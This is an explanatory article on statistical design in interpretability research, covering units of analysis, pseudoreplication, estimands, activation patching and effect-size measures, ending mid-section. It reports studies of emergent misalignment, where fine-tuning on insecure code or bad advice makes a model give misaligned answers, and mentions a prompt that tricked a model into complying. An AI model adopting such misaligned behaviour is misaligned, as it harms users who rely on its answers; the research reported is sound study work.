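# Choosing the unit of analysis and statistical design in interpretability experiments

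## What counts as one observation in an interpretability experiment?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes its mechanistic branch as the examination of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. In practice, a researcher reads or alters part of the network on many inputs and averages the results. The inputs often resemble one another, and often they all pass through a single network, so ten thousand measurements can carry far less evidence than ten thousand independent ones would. How much they carry depends on the unit of analysis, which is what the researcher counts as one independent observation when computing uncertainty.

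### Models and interventions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each token has a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, that passes from layer to layer. Each layer takes this list as input and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the token's initial representation plus everything the layers have added so far. Attention heads add information from other token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons transform the information at a single position. Activations are the numbers a component produces on a particular input, while parameters are set by training.

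A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as the tense of a sentence, from a model's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Researchers test whether it does by intervening on the model. Ablation removes or replaces a component's output to see how behaviour changes. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it has on a different input. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to push the output towards or away from a concept such as refusal. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to represent activations as a sparse combination of directions called features, and researchers hope that each feature matches one concept. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers think carries out a particular behaviour.

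Barez and colleagues write the effect of intervening on components S, for one input x, as

s(S, x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x) with S replaced),

where f is the model and M is some score of its output. They then average s over inputs that exercise the behaviour. That average ranges over inputs only. The parameters of f stay fixed throughout, which matters once somebody wants to say something about more than one trained network.

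### One experiment as a table of rows

The correct continuation of the prompt "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) makes prompts of this kind by putting pairs of first names into sentence templates and balancing which of the two names appears twice. Suppose experimenters write ten such templates and fill each one 1,000 times, drawing two names at random from a long list each time. They then run all 10,000 prompts through five models, which come from separate training runs of the same recipe and differ only in their random seed.

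In every run, the experimenters ablate one attention head. They decide beforehand to pick the head that, on a separate set of prompts, attends most strongly from the end of the prompt to the name mentioned once. They use this rule instead of naming a fixed position, such as "the third head in layer nine", because the head in that position may do something else in the next run. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for studying how networks change during training, cites a finding that the layers of the heads most responsible for telling word senses apart vary across seeds. The outcome is the fall in the natural logarithm of the probability of the right name. A fall of 0.69 means the probability has halved.

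| Training run | Template | Prompt | Log-probability, intact | Log-probability, head ablated | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A-1 | −0.40 | −1.30 | 0.90 |
| 1 | A | A-2 | −0.55 | −1.35 | 0.80 |
| 1 | B | B-1 | −0.70 | −1.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 | A | A-1 | −0.45 | −0.80 | 0.35 |
| 2 | A | A-2 | −0.60 | −0.90 | 0.30 |
| 2 | B | B-1 | −0.80 | −0.95 | 0.15 |

The full table has 10 × 1,000 × 5 = 50,000 rows.

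Prompt A-1 belongs only to template A, so prompts are nested in templates. If the experimenters had let the model write several responses to each prompt and scored every token, tokens would also be nested in responses, and responses in prompts. Runs and prompts are crossed, because every prompt goes through every run. A row in this table therefore resembles some rows because they share its template and others because they share its training run.

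Crossing is usually a deliberate choice and a good one. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends running both conditions on every test case and analysing the paired differences, so that the difficulty of each case cancels out. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) scores all models on the same test items. Because different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, the study keeps only the items that fit every model's length limit.

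Nesting can change the estimate as well as its uncertainty. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) fine-tuned a model on bad advice and had a second model judge its answers to 83 unrelated questions. Eight of the questions got 50 answers each per training seed, and the rest got four. The rate of misaligned answers is 27.7% when answers are first averaged within each question, but 23.0% when they are pooled, because the eight questions then supply 400 of the 700 answers per seed. Nadaf uses the question as the unit of analysis. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) similarly averages within each prompt before further analysis, combining the results from three replacement activations, each taken from a different donor input.

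### The statistics, in plain words

A population is everything a claim covers, and a sample is the part of it that somebody measured. For a narrow claim about run 1 and template A, the population is every prompt that template A and the list of names could produce, and the sample is the 1,000 prompts that were made. Another 1,000 would give a slightly different average. The standard error is the typical size of this variation, and for n independent observations with standard deviation s it equals s/√n. If the falls have a standard deviation of 0.40, the standard error is 0.40/√1,000, or about 0.013.

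A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method that, over many repetitions of the experiment, would contain the true value about 95% of the time. Here it extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 0.025, on either side of the average. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true effect were zero. The bootstrap estimates an interval by drawing a new sample of the same size from the original, with replacement, and recomputing the average. This is repeated perhaps 10,000 times, and the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of those averages.

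The ordinary forms of these tools all assume that observations are independent. The standard error s/√n shrinks as n grows, even if the extra rows add no new information, and a bootstrap that resamples single rows has the same problem.

Suppose that in the invented experiment the average fall over all 50,000 rows is 0.50, again with a standard deviation of 0.40, and the experimenters want to state what the training recipe produces on these ten templates. Treating each row as an observation gives a standard error of 0.0018 and an interval of about 0.50 ± 0.004. Suppose also that the averages within the five runs are 0.74, 0.29, 0.62, 0.35 and 0.50. Their mean is still 0.50, but their standard deviation is 0.186, so treating each run as an observation gives a standard error of 0.186/√5, or 0.083. With only five values, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.78, because it comes from Student's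 t distribution, which allows for a standard deviation estimated from few values. The interval then runs from 0.27 to 0.73. The row-level interval contains only one of the five run averages.

### Pseudoreplication

Ecologists call it pseudoreplication when a study counts measurements that depend on one another as independent observations. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, used the word more narrowly, for studies that test for a treatment effect when nobody has repeated the treatment or when the repetitions depend on one another. Hurlbert found it in 48 of 176 experimental studies (27%), and in 48% of those that used inferential statistics.

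In Hurlbert's main example, an ecologist wants to know whether maple leaves on the bed of a lake decay at different rates at depths of one metre and ten metres. The ecologist puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. A significance test on the sixteen bags is legitimate, he writes, but it can show only that the two spots differ, and two spots at the same depth might differ just as much. For the question about depth, the locations are the units, and the bags are closer to instruments for measuring each location. To generalise to a class of lakes, the ecologist would have to put bags in a sample of lakes.

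*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) applies the argument to laboratory animals. In one simulated example, two rats are drawn from a population with a true mean of 50, and each is measured ten times. Treating the twenty measurements as independent gives a 95% interval from 32.9 to 40.2 and p = 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, which is strong evidence for the false conclusion that the population mean differs from 50. Using one average per rat gives an interval from −46.3 to 119.4 and p = 0.287, reflecting how little information two rats provide about the population. Measuring the same two rats more times would narrow the first, incorrect interval without changing the second.

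Lazic also read one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*. Seventeen of its papers used inferential statistics, and only three gave enough detail to check. Two of those three had the error, and he suspected it in five of the other fourteen. One issue is weak evidence about a whole field, but larger surveys have had similar results. The neuroscientists Peter Kind and Constantinos Eleftheriou checked 645 mouse studies and found at least one affected figure in more than half of them, as they discuss in The Transmitter's interview *Sounding the alarm on pseudoreplication*. Eleftheriou adds that the error does not necessarily make a paper's result wrong.

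Schank argues in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?* that the whole concern about pseudoreplication comes from misunderstanding hypothesis testing and statistical independence. This disagreement does not affect the arithmetic in the two-rat example, and it may be partly about terminology, since Hurlbert accepts the test on the sixteen bags but objects to the conclusion about depth.

### Finding the unit

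Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, distinguish the entity a claim is about, the entity the experimenter randomly assigns to a condition, and the entity the experimenter measures. They define the sample size as the number of entities assigned. Krishnamachari similarly advises computing researchers to look for the level at which the experimental conditions are independently redrawn. For example, if a network simulation tracks a million packets in one run, with one seed and one topology, the run is the only experimental unit, and it is observed a million times.

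The rule that the unit of randomisation is the unit of analysis misleads in interpretability if applied mechanically. An experimenter can switch an ablation on or off separately for each prompt, or even each token, so the rule would always make the prompt or the token the unit. Lazic and colleagues guard against this with an example about mice. Nobody can show that outbred mice are cleverer than inbred mice by testing one strain of each, however many animals they use, because the claim is about strains.

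Lazic and colleagues describe a design in which each mouse receives treatments A and B twice, and they count four independent measurements per mouse. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, a published reply, objects that all four share the mouse's genes, age and surroundings, so counting them separately can produce too many false positives if the study is meant to cover more than that mouse. This objection seems right and important for interpretability, because a trained network is like the mouse in this design. Its prompts can be randomised freely, but they all run through the same parameters.

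So the test has to cover drawing cases as well as assigning conditions: at which level could the experimenter have assigned the condition afresh, or drawn a new case from the population the claim covers? For the invented experiment, the answers are as follows.

| Claim | What a fresh draw would replace | Observations in all 50,000 rows | Observations in the 1,000 rows from run 1, template A |
|---|---|---|---|
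| In run 1, the head matters on prompts from template A | The names in the prompt | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In run 1, the head matters on sentences of this kind | The template | 10 | 1 |
| This training recipe yields a head that matters on template A | The training run | 5 | 1 |
| Language models in general have such a head | The model, with its recipe | 1 | 1 |

The last column holds the same thousand numbers in every row. They count as a thousand observations about one template in one network, but only one observation about the recipe. A standard error can't be computed from one observation, because the usual formula for the standard deviation divides by n − 1, which is zero here. The uncertainty estimate for a claim about both the recipe and sentences of this kind has to include the variation across ten templates and across five runs.

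Narrow claims are still legitimate. A company that wants to know whether the model it is about to release contains a certain head doesn't need other training runs, because that model is the whole population. Likewise, someone who cares only about those ten sentences doesn't need more templates. The problem is wording a claim more broadly than the data support. According to *Position*, most circuit analysis studies a single model, and often a single checkpoint, meaning one saved state from one training run. With enough prompts and templates, such a study can support the first two claims in the table. But a sentence in its abstract about what "transformers" do is the fourth kind of claim, which a single model can't support.

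## What quantity should the experiment estimate?

The experimenters could use the 50,000 rows of the invented experiment to answer several questions, and the unit of analysis depends on which one they are asking. An estimand is the exact quantity an experiment is meant to estimate, defined before anyone analyses the data. An estimator is the procedure that approximates it from data, and the result is the estimate. The average fall of 0.50 was an estimate, but to say what it estimates, the experimenters have to define the effect on a single prompt, and then the prompts and models over which they summarise it.

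### The effect on one pair of inputs

Causal mediation analysis separates a treatment's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which also affects the disease. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this analysis to language models, with a neuron or attention head as the intermediate variable.

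Let x be the prompt "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and let x′ be a counterfactual prompt, such as the same sentence with three unrelated names. Let e be the component under study and M_e(x) the activation it has when the model reads x. Y(x, m) is the outcome score when the model reads x while the experimenters hold e's activation at m, so an unaltered run on x scores Y(x, M_e(x)). Swapping the whole prompt has the total effect

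TE = Y(x′, M_e(x′)) − Y(x, M_e(x)).

The swap changes e's activation and everything else in the network at once. To isolate the part that passes through e, keep the prompt at x and change only the activation:

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, M_e(x′)) − Y(x, M_e(x)).

This is the natural indirect effect, as defined for a component in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026). Activation patching computes it in three runs: one on x′ to store e's activation, one on x to record the score, and another on x with the stored activation in place. If the log-probability of "Mary" is −0.40 in the unaltered run and −1.30 in the patched run, S is −0.90.

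The direct effect, Y(x′, M_e(x)) − Y(x, M_e(x)), is the effect of changing everything except e. Direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total, because e may interact with the rest of the network. When Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in language models, the sum came close to the total, which surprised them given how non-linear these models are.

Many circuit-finding methods patch in the other direction. They run the model on x′ and restore the activation from x, which measures Y(x′, M_e(x)) − Y(x′, M_e(x′)). Suppose two heads both copy the right name and either one is enough. Patching one during a run on x changes nothing, so S is zero for each, yet restoring either one during a run on x′ recovers the answer. If the model needs both heads, patching either one on x loses the answer, but restoring only one on x′ doesn't recover it. A claim that a head "matters" is therefore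 ambiguous unless the experimenters state the direction of patching.

Vig and colleagues point out that anyone can run the same prompt through a network under both conditions, whereas a patient in a drug trial receives only one treatment and nobody observes what the other would have done. An interpretability experiment can therefore count the prompts that an intervention affects. A trial that compares two groups can estimate a drug's average benefit, but it can't show what share of patients benefited without further assumptions.

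### The parts of an estimand

To move from one pair of inputs to a population, take the expectation:

μ_e = E[S(e, x, x′)], with (x, x′) drawn from D.

E is the average over all pairs that D could produce, weighted by their probabilities. Because D is a joint distribution, it determines which prompts count and which counterfactual goes with each. The usual estimator is the average of S over a sample of pairs. The choice of D matters because S varies so much. For connections in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found standard deviations across inputs often near half the mean.

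The formula treats the model as fixed and assumes the summary statistic is a mean. A complete estimand specifies both the model and the summary statistic, bringing the number of parts to seven. Clinical trials use a similar list. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) sets common rules for testing medicines, and its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) builds an estimand from a treatment, a population, a variable measured on each patient and a population-level summary.

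| Part | In the invented experiment | Counterpart in a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The head that attends most strongly to the name mentioned once | Treatment |
| Intervention | Replace the head's output | Treatment |
| Counterfactual | Its output on the same template with three unrelated names | Treatment |
| Outcome metric | Log-probability of the right name | Variable |
| Input population | All prompts the ten templates and the list of names can produce | Population |
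| Model population | All training runs of one recipe | Population |
| Summary | Mean fall | Population-level summary |

The choice of counterfactual can decide the result, yet it is easy to leave vague. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices that define an ablation, including the replacement value, the token positions and the direction. They found that no two of seven earlier studies used the same combination. They also examined a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that reports what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries information that the model uses only to tell each token's position. Replacing that signal with the one from another input doesn't change the output, because positions are the same in every input, so the connection is left out of the circuit.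 Replacing the signal with zeros removes the position information, so the connection is included. Which answer is right depends on whether working out the position counts as part of the task.

The choice of metric can also change which component appears more important. Suppose removing head A cuts the probability of the right name from 0.90 to 0.45 on an easy prompt and has no effect on a hard one. Removing head B has no effect on the easy prompt but cuts the probability from 0.10 to 0.01 on the hard one. A matters five times as much as B if we measure the average fall in probability (0.225 against 0.045), but B matters more than three times as much as A if we measure the average fall in log-probability (1.15 against 0.35).

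ICH also requires a plan for intercurrent events, which happen after treatment starts and affect whether a measurement exists or what it means. For example, a patient may stop taking the drug or die. Similarly, strong steering can turn a model's answers into gibberish, which nobody can score for honesty. The experimenters might count gibberish as failure, or restrict the claim to prompts on which the model stays coherent. ICH warns against comparing only the patients in each group who avoided the event, since these patients may differ between groups. With a network, the experimenters can run every prompt with and without steering and keep only those whose answers are coherent both times, but they should then include that restriction in their definition of the input population.

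Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021) argue in *What Is Your Estimand?* that every quantitative study must state its estimand. They ask researchers to define a theoretical estimand without reference to any statistical model, then link it to an empirical estimand that data can reveal under stated assumptions, and only then estimate. ICH's list helps experimenters notice a missing part of the estimand, while their framework shows where an assumption enters. Suppose the theoretical estimand is the head's average effect on sentences that people actually write, and the empirical estimand is its average effect on ten templates. The link is then the assumption that the head behaves the same way on both, which drawing more names for the same templates cannot test.

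### Mean, median and share

Take ten prompts on which ablating a head produces these falls in log-probability:

2.6, 2.2, 1.0, 0.2, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.2, −0.2, −0.3.

The mean fall is 0.50, so the head helps on average. The median is −0.10, so on a typical prompt the model does slightly better without the head. The fall is positive on 40% of prompts, so the head helps on a minority of them. If only falls of at least 0.5 count, the share is 30%.

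All three are correct summaries of the same data. The mean is the right one for somebody who cares about the model's total loss over many prompts, since a few large falls dominate that total. The median describes the typical prompt and doesn't reflect the size of the large falls. The share measures prevalence, but it counts a fall of 0.01 the same as a fall of 2.6 unless the experimenters set a threshold in advance. They shouldn't report the mean and then write that the head "is used" on prompts of this kind, because most readers will take that as a statement about prevalence.

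A mean can also hide effects that cancel. Suppose ablation produces a fall of 0.8 when the names come in one order and a rise of 0.8 when they come in the other. A balanced set of prompts then has a mean change of zero, while a set with three quarters of its prompts in the first order has a mean fall of 0.4. The head behaves the same way in both sets, and only the mix of prompts differs. Name order does matter in real data. Miller and colleagues measured consistently higher scores for one order than for the other in a well-known GPT-2 circuit that picks the right name in such sentences.

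### Ratios

Miller and colleagues studied faithfulness, the degree to which a circuit alone reproduces the full model's performance. The usual measure for this task uses logits, the raw scores a model gives to tokens before converting them to probabilities. Let M be the full model's logit for the right name minus its logit for the wrong one, and let F be the same difference when only the circuit is intact. F/M is the proportion of M that the circuit recovers on one prompt. Here are four invented prompts.

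| Prompt | Full model, M | Circuit, F | Recovered, F/M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 80% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 600% |

Averaging F and M first and then dividing gives 1.95/2.275, or 86%. Dividing first and then averaging gives 210%. To see why, write r for F/M, so that F = rM. The definition of covariance gives E[F] = E[r]E[M] + Cov(r, M), and dividing by E[M] gives

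E[F]/E[M] = E[r] + Cov(r, M)/E[M].

The ratio of means equals the mean of ratios only if r and M are uncorrelated. When the highest ratios occur where M is small, the covariance is negative and the mean of ratios is larger. The ratio of means weights each prompt by M, so prompt 4 has little effect on it, but prompt 4 dominates the mean of ratios, which weights all prompts equally.

The original study of the GPT-2 circuit used the ratio of means and reported 87%. Miller and colleagues found substantially higher figures with the mean of ratios, and some individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. They conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and suspect that the averages for circuits like this one partly reflect very high scores offsetting very low ones. They recommend evaluating the worst case as well as the average. With a ratio, the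 worst case may just be a prompt on which the full model had almost no preference, so papers should also report the values of M.

Vig and colleagues define the total effect as the relative change in a ratio of two probabilities. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio is 13.1, so the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. Without rounding the two ratios first, it is 93.8, so rounding alone changes the effect by more than 1. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, which avoids dividing by a small baseline.

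### Four claims, four estimands

Here d = −S is the fall in the outcome, and δ is the smallest fall that matters. Four common claims have different estimands.

| Claim | Estimand | What the experimenters must sample |
|---|---|---|
| The effect exists in one case | d for one named pair (x, x′) in one model | Nothing |
| It holds on average | The mean of d over D | Pairs |
| It holds for most inputs | The share of pairs in D with d > δ | Pairs |
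| It holds for most models | The share of models whose mean d exceeds δ | Models, and pairs within each |

The first claim needs no standard error because d is computed exactly, but it supports no claim about other prompts. The second and third claims don't imply each other. In the ten prompts above, the average is positive but most values are negative. Nine falls of 0.1 and one rise of 2.0 would give a negative average with mostly positive values. The same can happen across models. Five training runs with average falls of 2.9, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1 have a mean of 0.50, although the head helps in only one of them. Whether any set of runs represents "most models" is a separate question that depends on how we define the population of models.

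*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) sorts claims by the evidence they need, using Judea Pearl's three-rung causal ladder. In the paper's example, a probe that predicts refusals from a layer's activations shows an association. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, averaged over test prompts, that shows an effect of intervention. A counterfactual question is about a single case, such as which change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that had tricked it into complying. Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one.

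Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems to conflict with what Vig and colleagues say about rerunning prompts. Vig and colleagues are right when the component and its replacement are both specified. Anyone can then compute the indirect effect on one prompt, which is a counterfactual quantity, and Joshi and colleagues themselves class patching of a single prompt as a counterfactual method. But a rerun doesn't settle what the model would have done if it had judged the request harmful, because nobody knows exactly which activations to change.

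### Identification assumptions

An estimand is identifiable if different values of it would lead to different data. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that many interpretability questions fail this condition because several incompatible explanations can fit the same measurements. A larger sample shrinks the standard error towards zero but doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

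The indirect effect is identifiable because the experimenter sets the activation and observes the result. Moving from S to a claim such as "this circuit performs the task" requires further assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list those for activation patching: the circuit includes every causal pathway, patching doesn't activate a dormant parallel one, and the metric captures the behaviour in question. For sparse autoencoders (SAEs), claims about features assume, among other things, that the learned directions are the model's own and that a feature doesn't split into simpler ones. These assumptions can fail. Lin and Liu cite an experiment in which about a third of a larger SAE's features were missing from a smaller SAE trained on the same data.

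They ask authors to state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and, if so, to name the strategy that identifies it. In the main text, authors should number their assumptions, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a possible falsifying result for each core one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. Joshi and colleagues offer an overlapping checklist that covers the estimand, the rungs of the method and the claim, the alternatives not ruled out, the robustness checks, and the models and tasks to which the claim is limited.

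Lin and Liu audited the main texts of ten papers and found no section on identification assumptions in any of them, though six discussed assumptions in part. They chose the ten deliberately and one person coded them, so the audit shows that prominent papers omit the section but not how common the omission is. Their larger audit of 30 papers also found no such section, and between 19 and 26 of the papers, depending on the coding rule, offered a validation score such as faithfulness in place of one. This audit is weaker evidence on this point because the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, so they could hardly have found a section in the main text. Their agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was also low (a kappa of 0.26, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

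In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues report that 53.5% of 185 claims used wording stronger than the method supports (95% interval 44% to 63%, from resampling whole papers). A language model, with human oversight, compared the rung of each method with the rung that the wording implied. When seven language models applied the same codebook with a fixed prompt, their rates ranged from 34% to 66%, so the figure depends heavily on the labeller. The word "encodes" shows the difficulty, since the codebook places it on the highest rung and the checklist on the lowest. Joshi and colleagues say that the rate measures how readers might take the language and isn't evidence that the findings are wrong.

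### Exploring first

There is a reasonable case against fixing one estimand early. Someone studying a network for the first time doesn't know which component matters, which metric is informative or which prompts belong together. Experimenters who committed to the mean over a balanced set of prompts could report an effect of zero and miss a head that helps with one name order and harms with the other. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, think it is good for a new field to start out flexible. They believe it now needs standards, but want them minimal and open to revision. Lin and Liu respond to the objection that their proposal is premature by saying that they impose no particular causal framework and only ask authors to state what their interventions already assume. They accept that sections stating these assumptions could turn into boilerplate,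 and want reviewers to look for substance.

Exploration and confirmation can also be separate stages. ICH expects that finding a good estimand will usually take several rounds, and says regulators will apply its principles more closely to confirmatory trials. But it insists that the question come first, and that the method of analysis not determine the estimand. Interpretability researchers can do the same by exploring one set of data freely, writing down the seven parts, and then estimating the quantity on new data. Running a prompt costs far less than enrolling a patient, so researchers making narrow claims have little reason to skip the second stage.

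Fresh data means new draws of whatever the claim generalises over, so a claim about a training recipe needs new runs. These may be too expensive for large models, in which case the honest course is to label the broad claim exploratory.

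## How should the size of an effect be reported?

Krishnamachari recommends reporting the absolute effect first, in natural units (such as 70 milliseconds), then the relative effect, with standardised measures only as a supplement. Interpretability has no unit as obvious as the millisecond. Researchers can express the same change in a model's output in several ways, and their choice affects how large the change looks and sometimes its sign.

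### Raw effects

A model turns its logits z into probabilities with the formula p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The usual outcome measures all come from these numbers:

- Logit difference is z_right − z_wrong, which equals ln(p_right / p_wrong).
- Log-probability is ln p_right, measured in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm.
- Probability is p_right.
- Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right answer has the highest logit.

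Suppose only "Mary" (right) and "John" (wrong) have any noticeable probability, and a head adds exactly 2 to the logit difference on each of four prompts.

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in probability | Change in log-probability | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | +5.9 points | +1.94 | Stays wrong |
| 0.40 | 0.83 | +43 points | +0.73 | Becomes right |
| 0.60 | 0.92 | +32 points | +0.42 | Stays right |
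| 0.99 | 0.999 | +0.9 points | +0.009 | Stays right |

The head does the same thing each time, but its effect on probability varies almost fiftyfold. This is why Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most when measures disagree. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so a head that always writes the same amount has roughly the same effect on the logit difference whatever the other components have done. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), which studies moral judgments, the probability of "acceptable" was below 0.1 on 59% of examples, so the compression at low probabilities would have made most shifts look negligible. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several measures and chose the average logit difference partly for the same reason.

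Probability can also miss components that hurt performance, because it can't fall far when it starts near zero. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched GPT-2 small's heads one at a time on the task of picking the right name, and flagged any head whose effect was two standard deviations from the mean. When they corrupted the prompts by swapping names, they flagged both of the heads known to push against the right name using logit difference, but only one using probability. When they used random noise instead, they flagged both heads with either measure.

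The logit difference can also mislead, because it doesn't show which of the two logits moved. A patch that damages the model indiscriminately tends to even out its probabilities. On a corrupted prompt, where the wrong name starts out likely, this raises the logit difference as if the patch had helped. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking each answer separately. Log-probability barely moves once the right answer is almost certain, and it doesn't distinguish a head that favours "Mary" from one that favours names in general.

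Accuracy ignores every change that doesn't alter the top answer, and it can't rise when a model already gets everything right or fall when it gets everything wrong. Heimersheim and Nanda still consider it well suited to confirming a circuit, since whether the model answers correctly may be what the researcher cares about. A continuous score can't replace accuracy for that purpose. In one case from *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), an estimate of how an edit would shift the probabilities of thirty candidate numbers cut the error by 88.9%, measured by KL divergence, which compares whole distributions. It still predicted 17 when the edited model preferred 15, because the two were nearly tied. The prompt was chosen because the answer had switched, so the case shows that such a miss can happen but not how often. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tests for a similar conflict, in which a faithfulness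 score ranks one circuit above another of equal size even though the higher-ranked circuit matches the full model on fewer held-out answers.

### Fractions of behaviour recovered

Zhang and Nanda divide the patching effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted prompts:

fraction restored = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted),

where LD is the logit difference. A value of 0 means the patch restored nothing and 1 means it restored everything. The fraction conceals the size of the gap, so restoring half of it could mean 3 logits or 0.1.

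A small gap in the denominator also makes the fraction unstable. Suppose the numerator is 0.3 and the denominator has a standard error of 0.15. If the denominator is 3.0, its 95% interval runs from about 2.7 to 3.3, and the fraction stays between 0.09 and 0.11. If the denominator is 0.2, its interval runs from −0.09 to 0.49, and the fraction could be anything above 0.6 or below −3.2. Nadaf reports a ratio only if the denominator's interval excludes zero, and otherwise marks the reference unusable.

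Clipping hides the problem without solving it. *Query Circuits* (2025) scores a circuit on a single query as

1 − min(|(L_model − L_circuit) / (L_model − L_corrupted)|, 1),

where L is performance. This keeps every score between 0 and 1 and penalises overshooting as much as undershooting. But a circuit that misses by 0.1 scores 0.975 when the gap is 4 and zero when the gap is 0.1. A circuit that misses by a hundred times the gap also scores zero.

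Full recovery doesn't guarantee a complete circuit. If helpful heads add 8 to the logit difference and harmful ones subtract 4, the full model has a difference of 4. A circuit with half of the helpful contribution and none of the harmful heads also has a difference of 4, so its recovery score is 100%. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. KL divergence penalises deviations in either direction, but it is also affected by variation that may not matter for the task.

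*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports both the fractional decrease in logit difference and the share of answers that flip, a useful combination. Reducing the logit difference from 3.0 to 0.5 is an 83% decrease and does not flip the answer. Reducing it from 0.4 to −0.1 is a 125% decrease and flips the answer, although the raw change is only a fifth as large.

### Standardised effects

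Cohen's d divides the difference between two means by their pooled standard deviation:

d = (x̄₁ − x̄₀) / s_pooled.

By convention, a Cohen's d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) applies d to the outputs of probes and gives its standard error as √[(n₁ + n₀)/(n₁n₀) + d²/(2(n₁ + n₀))]. With 100 sentences per condition and d = 0.5, the standard error is 0.14, provided the sentences are independent.

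Because d divides the gap by the standard deviation s, it grows without limit as s shrinks. A gap of 0.02 gives d = 0.5 if s is 0.04, and d = 40 if s is 0.0005. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports a d above 30 for every model in one comparison. Each condition had only three runs, which differed because of server nondeterminism, and the paper warns against interpreting the number as a conventional effect size.

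Cliff's delta avoids the division. It is Pr(X > Y) − Pr(Y > X), where X and Y are values drawn at random from the two conditions, so it ranges from −1 to 1 and doesn't change if the outcome is log-transformed. But it ignores how far apart the values are. If every X exceeds every Y by as little as 0.001, delta is 1.

A correlation depends on how much the data were averaged first. Suppose the distance between the two names in a template predicts how much ablating a head lowers performance. Distance accounts for 1% of the variance in this drop across single prompts, other differences between templates account for 3%, and differences between prompts within a template account for 96%. The correlation across prompts is √0.01 = 0.10. Averaging 100 prompts per template divides the within-template variance by 100 and leaves the rest unchanged, so the correlation across templates is √(1/4.96) = 0.45.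 Both correlations are correct, but the first describes how well distance predicts the drop for one prompt, and the second how well it predicts a template's average drop. The slope, which is the extra drop per additional word of distance, is the same in both cases, so reporting it avoids the ambiguity.

Pairing has a similar effect on d. When the same prompts go through both conditions, researchers can divide the mean difference by the standard deviation of the differences instead of the pooled standard deviation of the values. If both conditions have standard deviation s and correlate at ρ, the differences have standard deviation s√(2(1 − ρ)), so

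d_paired = d_unpaired / √(2(1 − ρ)).

At ρ = 0.5 the two are equal. At ρ = 0.99 the paired version is seven times as large.

### The persona-subspace study

Nadaf's July 2026 study of emergent misalignment shows how much these numbers can differ in real data. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. Earlier work found that the effect largely disappears if the same code is framed as teaching material. Nadaf asked whether this difference in intent already appears in the first step of training.

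The test set has 195 rows, each with a question, a misaligned answer and an aligned answer of similar length. The outcome is the margin, the log-probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one. For each row, Nadaf computed how fast the first training step would raise the margin, once for insecure code and once for the educational version. Several rows can share a question, so Nadaf grouped the 195 rows into 75 prompt clusters and averaged within each cluster before comparing the two conditions.

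| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean difference, insecure minus educational | 1,296,982 nats per unit step |
| 95% interval | 709,881 to 1,876,922 |
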